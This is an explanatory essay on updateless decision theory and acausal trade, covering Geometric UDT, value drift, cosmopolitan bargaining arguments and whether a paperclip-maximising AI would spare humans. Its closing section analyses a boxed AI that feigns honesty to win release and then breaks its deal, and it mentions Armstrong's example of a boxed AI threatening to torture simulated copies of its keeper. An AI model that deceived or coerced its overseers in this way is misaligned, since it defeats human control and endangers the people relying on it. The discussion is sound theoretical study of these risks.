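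An agent built from the start to follow the joint utility function has no other goal by which to judge the deal unprofitable, so Armstrong's argument won't persuade it. The argument does show that an agent with its own goal wouldn't modify itself to follow that function for profit. He adds that humans aren't ideal FDT agents, so they have no obligation to follow such a deal or to build machines that do.

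### Going back to earlier values

Some agents did have different goals earlier on. Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) discusses an agent that starts out caring about everyone. Whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so after enough observations it cares only about itself.

Such an agent wants something different from what it wanted earlier. Dai gives the example of an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist would want that copy to choose the two units, since either copy would be a continuation of the egoist. But when the time comes, that copy, still an egoist, takes the one unit for itself.

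The agent could remove the conflict by freezing its present values, or by deciding that the changes were mistakes and rewinding them. If it rewinds to before its first observation, it is no longer selfish. Dai expects that a machine of this kind would freeze its values, because it would judge the question by the values it has now. A human might think that rewinding was right, and Dai doesn't know which answer is correct. Rewinding would not change A's values, because A has wanted only paperclips since it was built.

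The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem for updateless agents. He starts from a version of UDT in which an agent returns to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly looks for the best policy from there, and then follows that policy. The earlier self knows less but somehow uses the later self's utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious, because an agent that goes back so far that it no longer knows who it is shouldn't still know what it cares about.

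Ngo first considered having the earlier self choose a policy that would serve all the utility functions it might come to have. That requires adding up different agents' utilities, and there is no standard way to do so. He next considered having the earlier self also choose a procedure for learning values, but decided that this wouldn't work either. He finally suggested that the agent also return to its earlier preferences, including those about how its values should change. The earlier self might then tell the later one to want something different. Ngo thinks this brings UDT closer to an ethical theory, though he isn't confident that the result would be useful.

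One critic replied that the suggestion adds little to ordinary UDT, because once someone has chosen a procedure for learning values, UDT can treat the procedure's output as one more observation. The critic also warned that an agent trying to do well across all the values it might have would favour whichever were easiest to satisfy. Ngo accepts some deals that favour the easier goal. If a coin toss decides whether lollipops or paperclips are easy to make, a paperclip maximiser might reasonably give its resources to a lollipop maximiser when lollipops are easy, if the lollipop maximiser would do the same when paperclips are easy. But he says it would be nuts to give everything to an agent that wanted to maximise pain just because pain was easy to produce.

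### Puppies and rainbows

Demski shows in *Geometric UDT* (2025) how values that are easy to satisfy can take over. In his example, the designers of a superintelligent AI have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities, puppies or rainbows. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will be able to tell which is right. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the one humans don't value is worth nothing.

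The AI can represent this uncertainty without changing the UDT formula. Its fixed utility function scores each world by rainbows or by puppies, depending on which humans in that world value. If each hypothesis about human values assigns utility only to outcomes in the world where it is true, the AI does best by making what the humans in each world want, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of only 50. So an agent that never updates its prior still learns human values and acts on them.

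The result changes if each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in worlds where it is false. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to another researcher. For example, the hypothesis that puppies are what matters would also assign value to puppies in the world where humans love rainbows. If each hypothesis gives both worlds equal weight, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while giving people in each world what they want is still worth 95.

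| Policy | Score if hypotheses care only about their own world | Score if they care about both worlds | Rainbow hypothesis's score, if it cares about both | Puppy hypothesis's score, if it cares about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 | 0 | 180 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Make the wrong item in each world | 0 | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| Make the right item in each world | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 |

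A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after it has seen that humans love puppies. The agent understands what it has seen, but its policy gives the evidence no weight.

Demski argues that a value can depend on a world that isn't real, because one world can contain facts about another. For instance, somebody might simulate what the AI would have done, and mathematics contains descriptions of both worlds. His example is someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by simple rules, even when no computer is running it. Designers could avoid the problem by giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy. Nesov's trade across a coin toss also relies on nosy values.

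A UDT agent's complete neglect of puppies also depends on there being no diminishing returns. If each hypothesis's score rose with the square root of the share of each world devoted to its item, the agent would make about 55% rainbows and 45% puppies in both worlds, still regardless of what the humans there wanted.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's remedy is to have the hypotheses bargain. The default policy, if they reach no agreement, is what an agent that does update on its observations would do. Here, that means making puppies when humans value puppies and rainbows when they value rainbows. The AI then applies the Nash bargaining solution, with this default policy π_b as the disagreement point. In *Geometric UDT*, it chooses the policy π with the highest product of gains,

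Π [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)],

with one factor for each hypothesis H_i. A second version raises each factor to the power of the hypothesis's probability, as Treutlein does for types of agent. The proposal gives a concrete form to the open-mindedness that Macé and colleagues introduced and Demski later defended.

In the puppies and rainbows case, the bargaining changes nothing. Suppose the AI devotes a share r of the rainbow world and a share s of the puppy world to rainbows, and puppies fill the rest. The rainbow hypothesis scores 100(r + s), against a default of 100, and the puppy hypothesis scores 90(2 − r − s), against a default of 90. Their gains are

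100(r + s − 1) and −90(r + s − 1).

One can gain only if the other loses, so the product is never above zero and the AI has no reason to leave the default. But it is indifferent among all policies with r + s = 1, including making the wrong item in each world, so the designers would have to add a rule for keeping the default in a tie.

The hypotheses can trade if one world is relatively better for making one of the items. Suppose rainbows are worth 150 when made in the puppy world, puppies are worth 95 when made in the rainbow world, and the other numbers stay the same. An ordinary UDT agent still makes only rainbows. A geometric UDT agent fills the rainbow world with puppies and the puppy world with 86% rainbows and 14% puppies. The rainbow hypothesis's score rises from 100 to about 129, and the puppy hypothesis's from 90 to 107.5. But if humans love puppies, they will live in a universe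 made mostly of rainbows. The deal benefits them only if they care that much about puppies in a world that doesn't exist.

Demski describes his method as replacing the designers' honest prior with a "fair" one. A policy that can't be improved for one hypothesis without harming another also maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. In the original case, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 47.4% instead of 50%, which makes all four policies equally good, so the AI no longer insists on rainbows.

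### Whether rainbows are the right answer

One reader thought that ordinary UDT was right. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the AI has no reason to find out and should make whichever item takes fewer resources to make. The reader thought this looks wrong only because real people want to follow a good process for working out what they value, rather than hold fixed probabilities about some ideal set of values, and that a correctly built AI would follow that process too.

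Demski agrees that the AI should make rainbows if "50% rainbows, 50% puppies" describes what people want. But he is concerned with a case where the percentages describe people's uncertainty about true values they can't yet state. He argues that they then shouldn't maximise their own estimate of expected utility if they know another policy is better by their true values, whatever those are.

This reply is too strong if the comparison is with ordinary UDT. If the true values are nosy and favour rainbows, always making rainbows scores 200, while Geometric UDT scores 100. Geometric UDT does guarantee that no hypothesis does worse than it would with an AI that learned human values and acted on them. Ordinary UDT risks a score of zero for a slightly higher average, so the dispute is partly about whether that guarantee is worth five points of expected utility. Many people would want the guarantee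 for a decision about the whole universe, but an expected-utility calculation gives it no weight beyond its effect on the average.

Another reader proposed a simpler fix, telling the AI to match its behaviour to the values it finds locally instead of promoting them everywhere. That would restore the score of 95 for making the right item. But the AI would then ignore whatever people do care about in other worlds, which Demski wanted it to respect.

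### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

Geometric UDT works badly when one hypothesis is the exact negative of another. Suppose the designers add a small chance that humans hate puppies as much as they might have loved them. Any gain for the puppy hypothesis is now an equal loss for its opposite, so any policy that harms neither leaves both with a gain of zero, which makes the product of all the gains zero. In the version where trade was possible, the AI could raise the rainbow hypothesis's score by 55 without changing the puppy score. Under Geometric UDT, this is no improvement, because 55 multiplied by zero is zero.

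A reader also noticed that the product of two losses is positive. The rule therefore has to exclude policies that cause a loss under even one hypothesis, or it could choose a policy that causes a loss under all of them.

If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change can help one without harming another. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning produces the hypotheses, since they tend to be drawn from a very broad range of functions. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition", a group of hypotheses chosen so that it very probably includes human values. The designers would then have to decide which values to leave out.

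A's designers made it certain that it wants paperclips. The bargain therefore has only one party and the product only one factor, so Geometric UDT recommends the same policy for A as ordinary UDT.

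## The argument from maximising one's own utility to cosmopolitan outcomes

Several writers have argued that even an agent with A's single goal would, if it reasoned well enough, spend much of its resources on other agents' goals, because doing so would get it the most paperclips. The outcome would be cosmopolitan, meaning that resources serve many agents' goals and not only those of whoever controls them.

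### The argument in five premises

The writers differ over the details, but their arguments have roughly this form:

1. Other agents with other goals exist, or might have existed, and what they do affects things that A cares about.
2. There is a link between A's choice to help them and their choice to help A, because they reason alike or can predict one another.
3. There are gains from trade, so A gets more paperclips when everyone helps than when nobody does.
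4. The best way for everyone to help is to maximise one compromise utility function.
5. The weights in that function reach widely enough to cover agents with little or no power.

If all five are true, A gets the most paperclips by acting on behalf of everybody. The first four would be enough for a deal among agents that have something to offer. The fifth, which is the hardest to defend, extends the deal to agents that have nothing to offer.

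### Drescher's golden rule

The computer scientist Gary Drescher gave an early version of the argument in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) introduces it with a puzzle about raising a hand. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that a past state has property P if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is up exactly a billion years later. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had property P, he only has to raise his right hand. This neither causes nor changes the past, but he can't sensibly raise his hand and expect the past to have lacked P. He concludes that it can make sense to act for the sake of things one can't cause.

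He then turns to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get $99 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Like Hofstadter, he argues that players who are sure to find the correct answer will find the same one, so each should cooperate. Cooperating costs $1 and the other player's cooperation is worth $99, so a player should cooperate if doing so raises the chance of the other's cooperation by just over one percentage point, compared with the 33 percentage points that A needs in the paperclip game.

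Drescher's most important step is to drop the assumption that help must be returned by the person who received it. A person deciding whether to help a stranger may be in the same position as a third person deciding whether to help the first. If the two decisions are alike enough, helping the stranger goes together with being helped, even though the third person will never hear about it. Drescher calls this "subjunctive reciprocity", and it is close to the golden rule and Kant's categorical imperative. He applies it even to someone who has already been helped, just as he would leave the thousand dollars behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Anyone who would take both transparent boxes will also reject this part of his golden rule.

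In a 2006 review of *Good and Real*, Clark admired the attempt to base ethics on enlightened self-interest but said the book's central idea wasn't intuitive to him after a first reading. Another review, also titled *Good and Real* (2009), accepted Drescher's conclusions but not his reasoning. Drescher's relation between an act and the things it doesn't cause is supposed to be more than correlation but less than causation, and the reviewer couldn't see what that would be. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals again, and Drescher acknowledged that he had no precise theory of them. He also said that he had argued only for perfectly rational players who know that the others are perfectly rational, and that the case of people with more limited rationality was open. Yudkowsky praised the book but thought Drescher was trying to get far too much morality out of decision theory. According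 to Wei Dai, Drescher later came to think the book's decision theory was inadequate.

### One set of preferences for everyone

In 2009, Dai suggested a single compromise among all sufficiently intelligent agents by extending a deal between two. Two agents in the same world that know each other's source code ought to cooperate, and one way to do so is to adopt a common set of preferences. The same should hold for two agents in different possible worlds, if each has identified the other. Repeating this step, or making one enormous deal at the start, would include all the other agents. Dai noted that the shared preferences might not take the form of maximising expected utility.

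Nesov didn't think this required anyone to change what they wanted. Three cooperating agents can equally well be described as two agents, one of them a merged pair, or as a single agent. He thought the overall deal had to leave everyone better off than the deals they could make in smaller groups, and he set the weights by how much control each party had over the world. Dai asked whether the rule for setting the weights would have to be so obvious that everyone would arrive at it without discussion. Economists have defended a variety of bargaining rules, which suggests that no rule is that obvious.

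Nesov's weights depend on the chance that an agent with a given goal would have come to power, and a reader asked from what point in time A should measure that chance. A rival project that nearly succeeded last year may have had a one-in-three chance by last year's evidence. By the evidence available before life began, both its goals and A's had practically no chance. In response, Nesov relied on his restriction to agents that A can identify and that would help in return. This keeps the deal workable, but the deal then covers far fewer agents than one among all agents in all possible worlds.

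### Alexander's pact

Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculative essay for April Fools' Day, took the idea furthest. He imagines two superintelligent machines, one built by humans to make paperclips and the other built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy to make thumbtacks. A war would use up resources on both sides and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. If both know that the paperclip machine would win with a probability of 60%, they can instead rewrite themselves as one machine whose goal is a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander calls this a values handshake. Its advantage over dividing up the territory is that the merged machine can use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

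Alexander then supposes that every mathematically consistent universe exists, an idea associated with the physicist Max Tegmark, and that superintelligences end up controlling many of these universes. The superintelligences can't reach each other, but each can work out which others probably exist, what pact they would all accept, and what the average of their values would be. Each then adopts those values. He argues that every sane superintelligence should join the pact, since joining is always better than staying out, even from a purely selfish standpoint.

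At this stage a weak member still has little influence. Alexander then treats strength like the coin in a counterfactual mugging. Strong members may decide to give weak ones extra weight, to do better in the worlds where they would have been weak themselves. He illustrates this with a poor person who tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if their positions were reversed, provided the other would do the same. Alexander admits that the story ignores whether the poor person could predict the rich one, and whether the resolution came before they knew who was poor. If the members accept the reasoning, they maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians take morality to require.

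Alexander gives three reasons why the pact's members would also care about mortals who have no superintelligence. Some members will have inherited altruistic values from the species that built them. A mortal species may later build a superintelligence that will join only if its creators are treated well. And mortals might earn a kind of provisional membership by promoting the pact's aims where its members have no direct power.

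### Norms instead of a merger

Andrew Critch, who proved the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, thinks that both one-to-one trades and simulation are the wrong place to start. Civilisations that simulate each other face the same endless regress as programs that run each other. They can avoid it by reasoning about each other instead, and Critch recommends a short relative of Löb's theorem called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps some norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose each party keeps the norm if it can prove "□x → x", meaning that the norm holds if it provably holds. Then □(□x → x) implies x, and the parties can prove x as follows:

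1. If x is true, "□x → x" is true as well, so □x implies □(□x → x).
2. By the parties' rule, □(□x → x) implies x. So □x implies x.
3. That is a proof of "□x → x", which establishes □(□x → x).
4. By the parties' rule again, x.

Critch suggests that a civilisation should look for norms that nearly everyone would endorse on reflection. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing this, very approximately. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he expects the norms to look ordinary. His main candidates concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Very different beings could independently arrive at "get my consent before entering my home", but not at "copy this season's fashions". Applied on a cosmic scale, the consent norm means that aliens should get some form of consent before they visit Earth.

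Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their utility functions. Critch answered that merging is risky to commit to. The civilisations have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and one might exaggerate its preferences beforehand to get more out of the merger. They would also have to check that no group of them could do better by banding together against the merged goal. He therefore thinks they need norms about boundaries before they can merge safely.

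The norms would also give the weak something different, which is protection for the territory they already have. If A respects B's boundaries, B keeps its ten units and makes ten thumbtacks, but A makes none for B. B gets no protection if it never had any territory. Critch doesn't expect the norms to be compelling enough that every powerful machine would discover and obey them.

| Version | What links the agents | What they settle on | Who benefits |
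|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher | They solve the same problem correctly | A golden rule | Anyone in a position like the agent's own |
| Dai and Nesov | They know each other's source code | One set of preferences | Agents that would help in return, by their control |
| Alexander | They model each other's universes | Total utility of all willing to join | Members, and mortals indirectly |
| Critch | They reason about what all would accept | Norms, especially about boundaries | Anyone with a boundary to respect |

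### An agent that cares only about its own region

Oesterheld limits his argument for cooperation across a large universe to agents that care about what happens in distant civilisations. Suppose A cares only about paperclips in its own galaxy. If every distant agent switched to making paperclips, A would gain nothing, so it has no reason to make thumbtacks for them. The argument's first premise is then false, however strong the links between the agents are.

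A can still bargain with neighbours who can reach its galaxy. It can also trade with agents that might have controlled the same galaxy, if it cares how many paperclips the galaxy would have contained in that case. For example, if a coin toss decides whether somebody builds A or B, the paperclips that B would have made on tails would have been in A's galaxy, though not in the actual world.

Simulation might also let a distant agent affect what A cares about. Alexander uses an example from Stuart Armstrong in which an AI confined to a box tells its keeper that it has created a million conscious copies of him, all hearing the same message, and will torture them unless he lets it out. The keeper can't be sure that he isn't one of the copies. Similarly, if A might be inside a simulation, it would have a reason to please whoever ran it, since that agent could affect what A regards as its own galaxy.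 But this depends on how likely A thinks it is that such a simulator exists and wants thumbtacks. If A cares only about the galaxy outside any simulation, it would have no such reason.

### How far the links reach

A must be linked to agents unlike itself, and *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* accepts that this link weakens as agents become more different. It responds that A probably has some weak connection to a vast number of agents, and adds that an agent can probably use only a small part of its total influence. As in the case of a billion As and a billion Bs, large numbers help only if A's choice is strong enough evidence about the other agents' choices, relative to how strongly it is evidence about the choices of agents that share A's goal.

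Dai's pair-by-pair extension is vulnerable here. In a long row of agents, each might be 80% likely to follow its neighbour's change of mind, with no other connection between them. If A switches to cooperating, the chance that the switch reaches the fourth agent along is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For the fifth it is just under 33%, slightly less than A needs with the usual payoffs. So even if every neighbouring pair could cooperate, A may have no reason to cooperate with agents further along. Exact knowledge of each other's source code would avoid the problem, which is why Dai began with it.

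In another of Dai's examples, two people each design an AI. The AIs will face puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other with their code hidden. Each designer gets their own AI's total score. A designer who would defect in person has the same reason to build an AI that defects. That AI could handle every other puzzle as logical decision theory recommends and still defect against its counterpart. Advanced reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that two agents' decisions are linked, because each agent may still act on its designer's choice.

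Heinen (2022) argues in *Universes Out of Sync* that Alexander's superintelligences couldn't trade, whether or not their simulations were perfect. Heinen counts a perfect simulation of a universe as real because it would be indistinguishable from a real one. Since Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, Heinen concludes that a superintelligence couldn't learn anything from a perfect simulation it was running. This objection fails because Alexander's assumption is about causally separate universes. A superintelligence can inspect a simulation running on its own computer like any other program, even if the simulation exactly resembles something far away.

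Heinen's objection to imperfect simulations is better. A small error would grow until the simulation no longer matched the real universe, and nobody could detect the mismatch without observing that universe. A simple machine also couldn't keep up with a more complex one, so all the parties would have to limit their complexity. But they could agree on a limit only through the kind of trade the limit is supposed to make possible.

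This is a serious problem for Alexander's picture of superintelligences tracking one another moment by moment. It matters less for other versions of the argument, since FairBot needs only a proof about what the other program will do, and Oesterheld's agents need only a correlation. But Oesterheld's agents still have to estimate which goals are common elsewhere, and two agents with different estimates will aim for different compromises.

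Heinen also doubts that everything is mathematical, given how little anyone understands consciousness. If he is right, Alexander's idea of moving a dying person's consciousness into a simulation may not work. The pact could still work without that idea, and a very large physical universe would contain other agents just as Tegmark's mathematical one would.

### Whether joining always pays

Alexander's claim that joining is always better depends on the terms. Suppose the two machines are competing for 100 units of material and a war would destroy 20 of them. With a 60% chance of winning, the paperclip machine expects 48 paperclips from fighting. The 60–40 handshake gives it 60, and even an equal split gives it 50. If its chance of winning is 90%, it expects 72 paperclips from fighting, so it would accept a 90–10 handshake but refuse an equal split. With these losses, both sides prefer an equal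 split to fighting only if each has less than a 62.5% chance of winning.

Agents in separate universes have no war to avoid, so any gain from cooperating has to come from another source, such as diminishing returns or differences in the resources each needs to achieve a goal.

A merger can also lead members to stop pursuing some goals. Oesterheld points out that when cooperators disagree about an issue and the two sides are equally strong, none of them should act on either view. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should take some of the money they would spend cancelling each other out and give it to a cause they both support. Both sides gain, though neither gets what it was campaigning for.

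### Bargaining as if one might have been weak

Suppose A has 90 units of material and B has 10, and each agent's utility is the square root of the amount of the item it wants. If they split everything equally, A's utility falls from 9.49 to 7.07. Once A knows that it is the stronger agent, it has no reason to agree.

Now suppose A is updateless and its prior gave it an equal chance of being the agent with 10 units. If each agent keeps what it has, A's average utility across the two cases is 6.32, compared with 7.07 if they always split equally. Sharing is therefore better for A by its prior, provided that B would have split equally too and A's choice is strongly enough linked to B's. This is the best case for Alexander's step from unequal to equal weights, and it depends on several assumptions.

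For the equal split to be worthwhile, A needs diminishing returns, as in the coin-toss trade, and a prior probability of being the strong one no higher than about 62%. Its designers must also not have built in the knowledge that it would be strong. Armstrong's objection that insurance against never existing comes too late also applies to insurance against weakness.

Drescher's golden rule faces a similar difficulty. Suppose ten agents are ranked by power, and each except the weakest can give up one unit to provide the next weaker agent with three. Nobody can help the strongest agent, so if it knows its position, it keeps its unit. The second agent can then expect no help whatever it does, so it keeps its unit too, and so on down the order. But suppose each agent chooses as though it might have been anywhere in the order. Under a policy of helping, it has a 90% chance of giving up one unit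 and a 90% chance of receiving three, for an average gain of 1.8 units. Even the weakest agent then receives three units, though it gives nothing.

Powerful agents also have a less demanding reason to be modest. An agent that controls a galaxy may still have goals that are rare in the universe as a whole, so it could have very little power within the pact. Oesterheld thinks any multiverse would be too complicated for anyone to expect to learn much about who gains from a given set of weights. Values that lose influence here may be gaining it elsewhere. He recommends becoming updateless before learning anything that would tempt one to demand different terms.

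But uncertainty about who is powerful isn't enough to justify equal weights. Oesterheld would probably want an agent's gains to be proportional to the resources that agents with its values contribute, because otherwise agents with widely held values would have less reason to join. This view is closer to Alexander's 60–40 handshake than to the equal weights that replace it.

### Allies and friends

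Even if A ends up helping everyone in the order, it cares about none of them. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* contrasts a despotic agent with a cosmopolitan one. A clever despot that wins control of the universe may give something to its defeated rivals, because it was once unsure of winning and wanted them to do the same for it if they won. The essay describes such an agent as having "allies, not friends". The cosmopolitan agent also helps those who never had any chance of winning, and so gives up influence across all the possible worlds taken together.

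An observer who sees only one world might not be able to tell the despot from an agent with cosmopolitan values, since both give resources to others. The difference would appear if they met someone who couldn't have helped the despot under any circumstances, or if the despot discovered that a trading partner had never been linked to it. In either case, the despot would withhold resources, but the agent with cosmopolitan values would have no reason to.

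Cosmopolitan values raise the question of who should count. One example in the essay is a universe with two humans, Alice and Bob, and two chickens. Alice thinks a human should get ten times as much say over resources as a chicken, while Bob thinks the two should get an equal say. Both humans would spend 40% of their allowance on themselves, 40% on each other, 10% on their house and 10% on the chickens. The chickens would spend everything on themselves and each other.

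| Who sets the allowances | Each human ends up with | Each chicken ends up with | The house ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 36.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Bob | 20% | 27.5% | 5% |

Bob's chickens end up with more than the humans because they receive gifts but give the humans none. Alice and Bob have identical tastes and both care about everyone, yet Alice would be better off if Bob were a pure despot who spent everything on things they both like.

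The essay then considers a council whose members keep passing influence to whomever they care about until the flows balance. If even one member accepts influence and gives none away, that member ends up with all of it. Excluding such members doesn't solve this, because two members who care only about each other will together end up with all the influence. To prevent this, the essay proposes building the council up from small groups and giving more of a vote to those who care more about outsiders.

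A pact based on trade doesn't have this weakness, because each member compares the deal with what it would get alone and leaves if the deal is worse. This protects members from exploitation but also gives them a reason to exclude anyone with nothing to offer.

### Who a trade leaves out

If agents help one another only for what they get in return, several groups have no claim on the pact:

- Minds that can't affect anything. The essay imagines a conscious being with no means of acting on the world at all, which would need help more than most and could never repay it.
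- Animals such as the chickens, whose behaviour doesn't depend on what others would do for them.
- Agents that would act the same way whatever A did, like Soares's cooperate-rock.
- Agents whose goals had almost no chance of gaining power, since weights based on power or probability give them a share close to zero.
- Agents that can produce only things that no other member wants, even indirectly.

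Choosing as if one might have been weak helps some of these groups more than others. A can imagine having been a weak paperclip maximiser, because that agent would have shared A's goal and way of reasoning, but it can't imagine having been a chicken in the same sense. Unless excluding chickens is evidence that stronger agents will exclude A, the policy "help the next weaker agent unless it is a chicken" gives A the same benefits as the more generous policy while using fewer of its resources.

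Critics of Alexander's pact could say the same about his mortals. A species that will never build a superintelligence has no future member to bargain for it, and if it can't promote the pact's aims, it can't earn provisional membership either. Only the first of his three reasons, that some members already care about beings like these, covers such a species. That reason relies on cosmopolitan values, which the argument was supposed to do without, though a very small amount might be enough.

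### Goods that many agents value

*Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how a small amount of concern for others could have a large effect. It defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

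Without an agreement, they all make simulations. If they all agree to make the common good instead, each benefits from a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone's utility rises a thousandfold. In general, when N equally wealthy people value their private good m times as much as the common good, switching entirely to the common good multiplies everyone's utility by N/m, which is a gain when N is larger than m.

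Swapping favours can't match this. If two parties with linear goals each control a galaxy, they can at best roughly double what each gets, by finding a use for both galaxies that suits each of them almost perfectly. A hundredfold gain would require a use that is close to ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, and probably none exists.

Suppose a hundred agents like A and B each want a different item but also value gardens, wherever they are, at a twentieth of an item. Each has ten units of material. Working alone, each makes ten of its own item. If they pair up and make each other's items at three per unit, each gets 30 of its own item. If they all make gardens at one per unit, there are 1,000 gardens, worth 50 items to each agent. With a thousand agents, the gardens would be worth 500 items to each, while swapping would still give each agent 30. The original A, which wants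 only paperclips, gets no value from any number of gardens.

The usual obstacle is free-riding, since each person would most like to fund their own good while everyone else funds the common good. Forethought considers a case with ten billion people and $100 trillion. These people value basic goods with diminishing returns and simulations of themselves linearly, and they value the common good five billion times less than simulations.

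| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Own simulations | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly all | $0 |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could achieve this. A contract that everyone must sign will fail if one person refuses, but if only 90% must sign, each person is tempted to leave it to the others. People who expected a deal might even change themselves to stop caring about the common good, so that they wouldn't have to pay for it. For people who can affect each other, Forethought prefers a government that can tax them.

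Evidential cooperation avoids free-riding, because an agent whose choice is evidence about the others' choices can't expect them to contribute while it doesn't. It should fund the common good if m is smaller than this ratio, with each agent weighted by how strongly its choice is linked:

(linked agents that share the common value) ÷ (linked agents that share the private value).

This improves the prospects for cooperation with agents that care mostly about their own region. Suppose someone values a good at home a thousand times as much as a common good anywhere, and has a 1% link to each of a million distant agents that also value the common good. Those links count for as much as 10,000 perfect ones, so funding the common good is worth about ten times as much to this person as funding the good at home. The same applies to a dictator who controls all of Earth and would fund only private goods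 if nobody else existed. The argument requires an agent to care about what happens outside its region, but only very slightly.

A trade could most plausibly help those who have nothing to offer, such as animals or powerless minds, if many powerful agents each care a little about them. Helping them is then a common good, and a pact among the agents could fund it heavily even though no member would have done so alone. The outcome depends less on how much each member cares than on which concerns they share.

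Forethought is unsure how far these results extend. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to causes they care about, regardless of how much good the money does. If people have such preferences, coordination wouldn't raise spending on common goods. If their values have nothing in common, there is no common good to fund. A group with many shared values is also easier to threaten, because one threat can target something they all value.

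Cooperating with the largest group doesn't always benefit an agent most. A nationalist who values the nation's benefit a hundred times as much as humanity's common good would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people. Some widely held values, such as a wish to punish wrongdoers excessively, might also be worthless or harmful to act on. Cooperation with distant and very different minds could favour goods with broader appeal than human ones, but the values shared by civilisations able to cooperate this way might mostly be those that helped them develop that ability, such as survival, growth and knowledge.

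## Whether an AI with alien goals would leave anything to humans

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov applied his idea of trade between possible worlds to human survival. Suppose humans try to build an aligned AI, one that wants what they want, but get a paperclip maximiser instead. Nesov imagined that this machine might wipe out humanity before working out what its decision theory implied. It would then realise that humans might have built the aligned AI, which would have turned part of its universe into paperclips in return for a share of the maximiser's universe. So the maximiser would set aside a share for humans and restore them from whatever records had survived.

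This is like the coin toss between A and B, except that the coin is replaced by p, the humans' chance of success. Suppose the paperclip maximiser gives humans one planet if they fail, and the aligned AI makes k planets' worth of paperclips if they succeed. Judged by its prior, the paperclip maximiser expects to gain if pk is greater than 1 − p. If p is 20%, humans have to offer more than four planets in return for one. Many people would accept that trade, giving up several distant planets to save the one their families live on.

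Nesov's weights depend on each goal's chance of coming to power, so humans would get a share because they had a real chance of building an aligned AI, not because they created the paperclip maximiser. This answers one reader's objection that a machine that gives simpler possibilities more weight would hardly consider human values, which are very complicated.

### Why Soares expects no deal

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which includes a few paragraphs by Yudkowsky, Soares rejects hopes of this kind. Humans who build a paperclip maximiser by accident, and would have built it whatever it was going to do later, are in the position of the rock with "cooperate" written on it, so the machine would get no extra paperclips by rewarding them for building it.

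He then imagines a human who has the machine locked in a box and offers to release it in exchange for half the universe. The human studies the machine's code without fully understanding it, guesses that there is a 50% chance it will keep the deal, and lets it out because a quarter of the universe in expectation seems worth the risk. Soares thinks the human will get nothing. A machine that planned to break the deal would have looked the same to the human and been released too, and it would make twice as many paperclips as one that kept the deal.

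Suppose the keeper has probability h of releasing a machine that would keep the deal and probability t of releasing one that would break it. If the keeper asks for a share s of the universe, keeping the deal is worth h(1 − s) to the machine and breaking it is worth t. If the keeper asks for half, the machine does better by keeping the deal only if the keeper is more than twice as likely to release an honest machine as a treacherous one. That is hard to achieve, because a treacherous machine has a strong incentive to imitate an honest one.

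Soares adds that anyone who could tell the two apart wouldn't need the deal. They could keep a superintelligent machine switched off unless it wrote the program for a second AI that they could confirm would devote 99.9% of the universe to human values and 0.1% to paperclips. If it refused, they could try another machine. He thinks being able to check that an alien mind will keep a bargain is most of what it takes to build an aligned AI.

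This is a strong argument against any bargain present-day humans might make for themselves. It is weaker against Nesov's trade, in which an aligned superintelligence does the checking in a world where humans succeeded. That AI might be able to predict a paperclip maximiser very well.

### Asking for much less

The keeper's position also looks better if the request is small. If s is a trillionth, the keeper needs to be just very slightly more likely to release an honest machine than a treacherous one. Soares considers a request for a single star, roughly one part in 2⁷⁵ of what a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and still expects the machine to refuse. The machine could examine the keeper's brain and see that the keeper had never looked at the relevant part of the machine's code, so the keeper's decision didn't depend on what the machine was going to do. It would need only as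 much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, and Soares thinks a superintelligence could easily gather that much with a star at stake.

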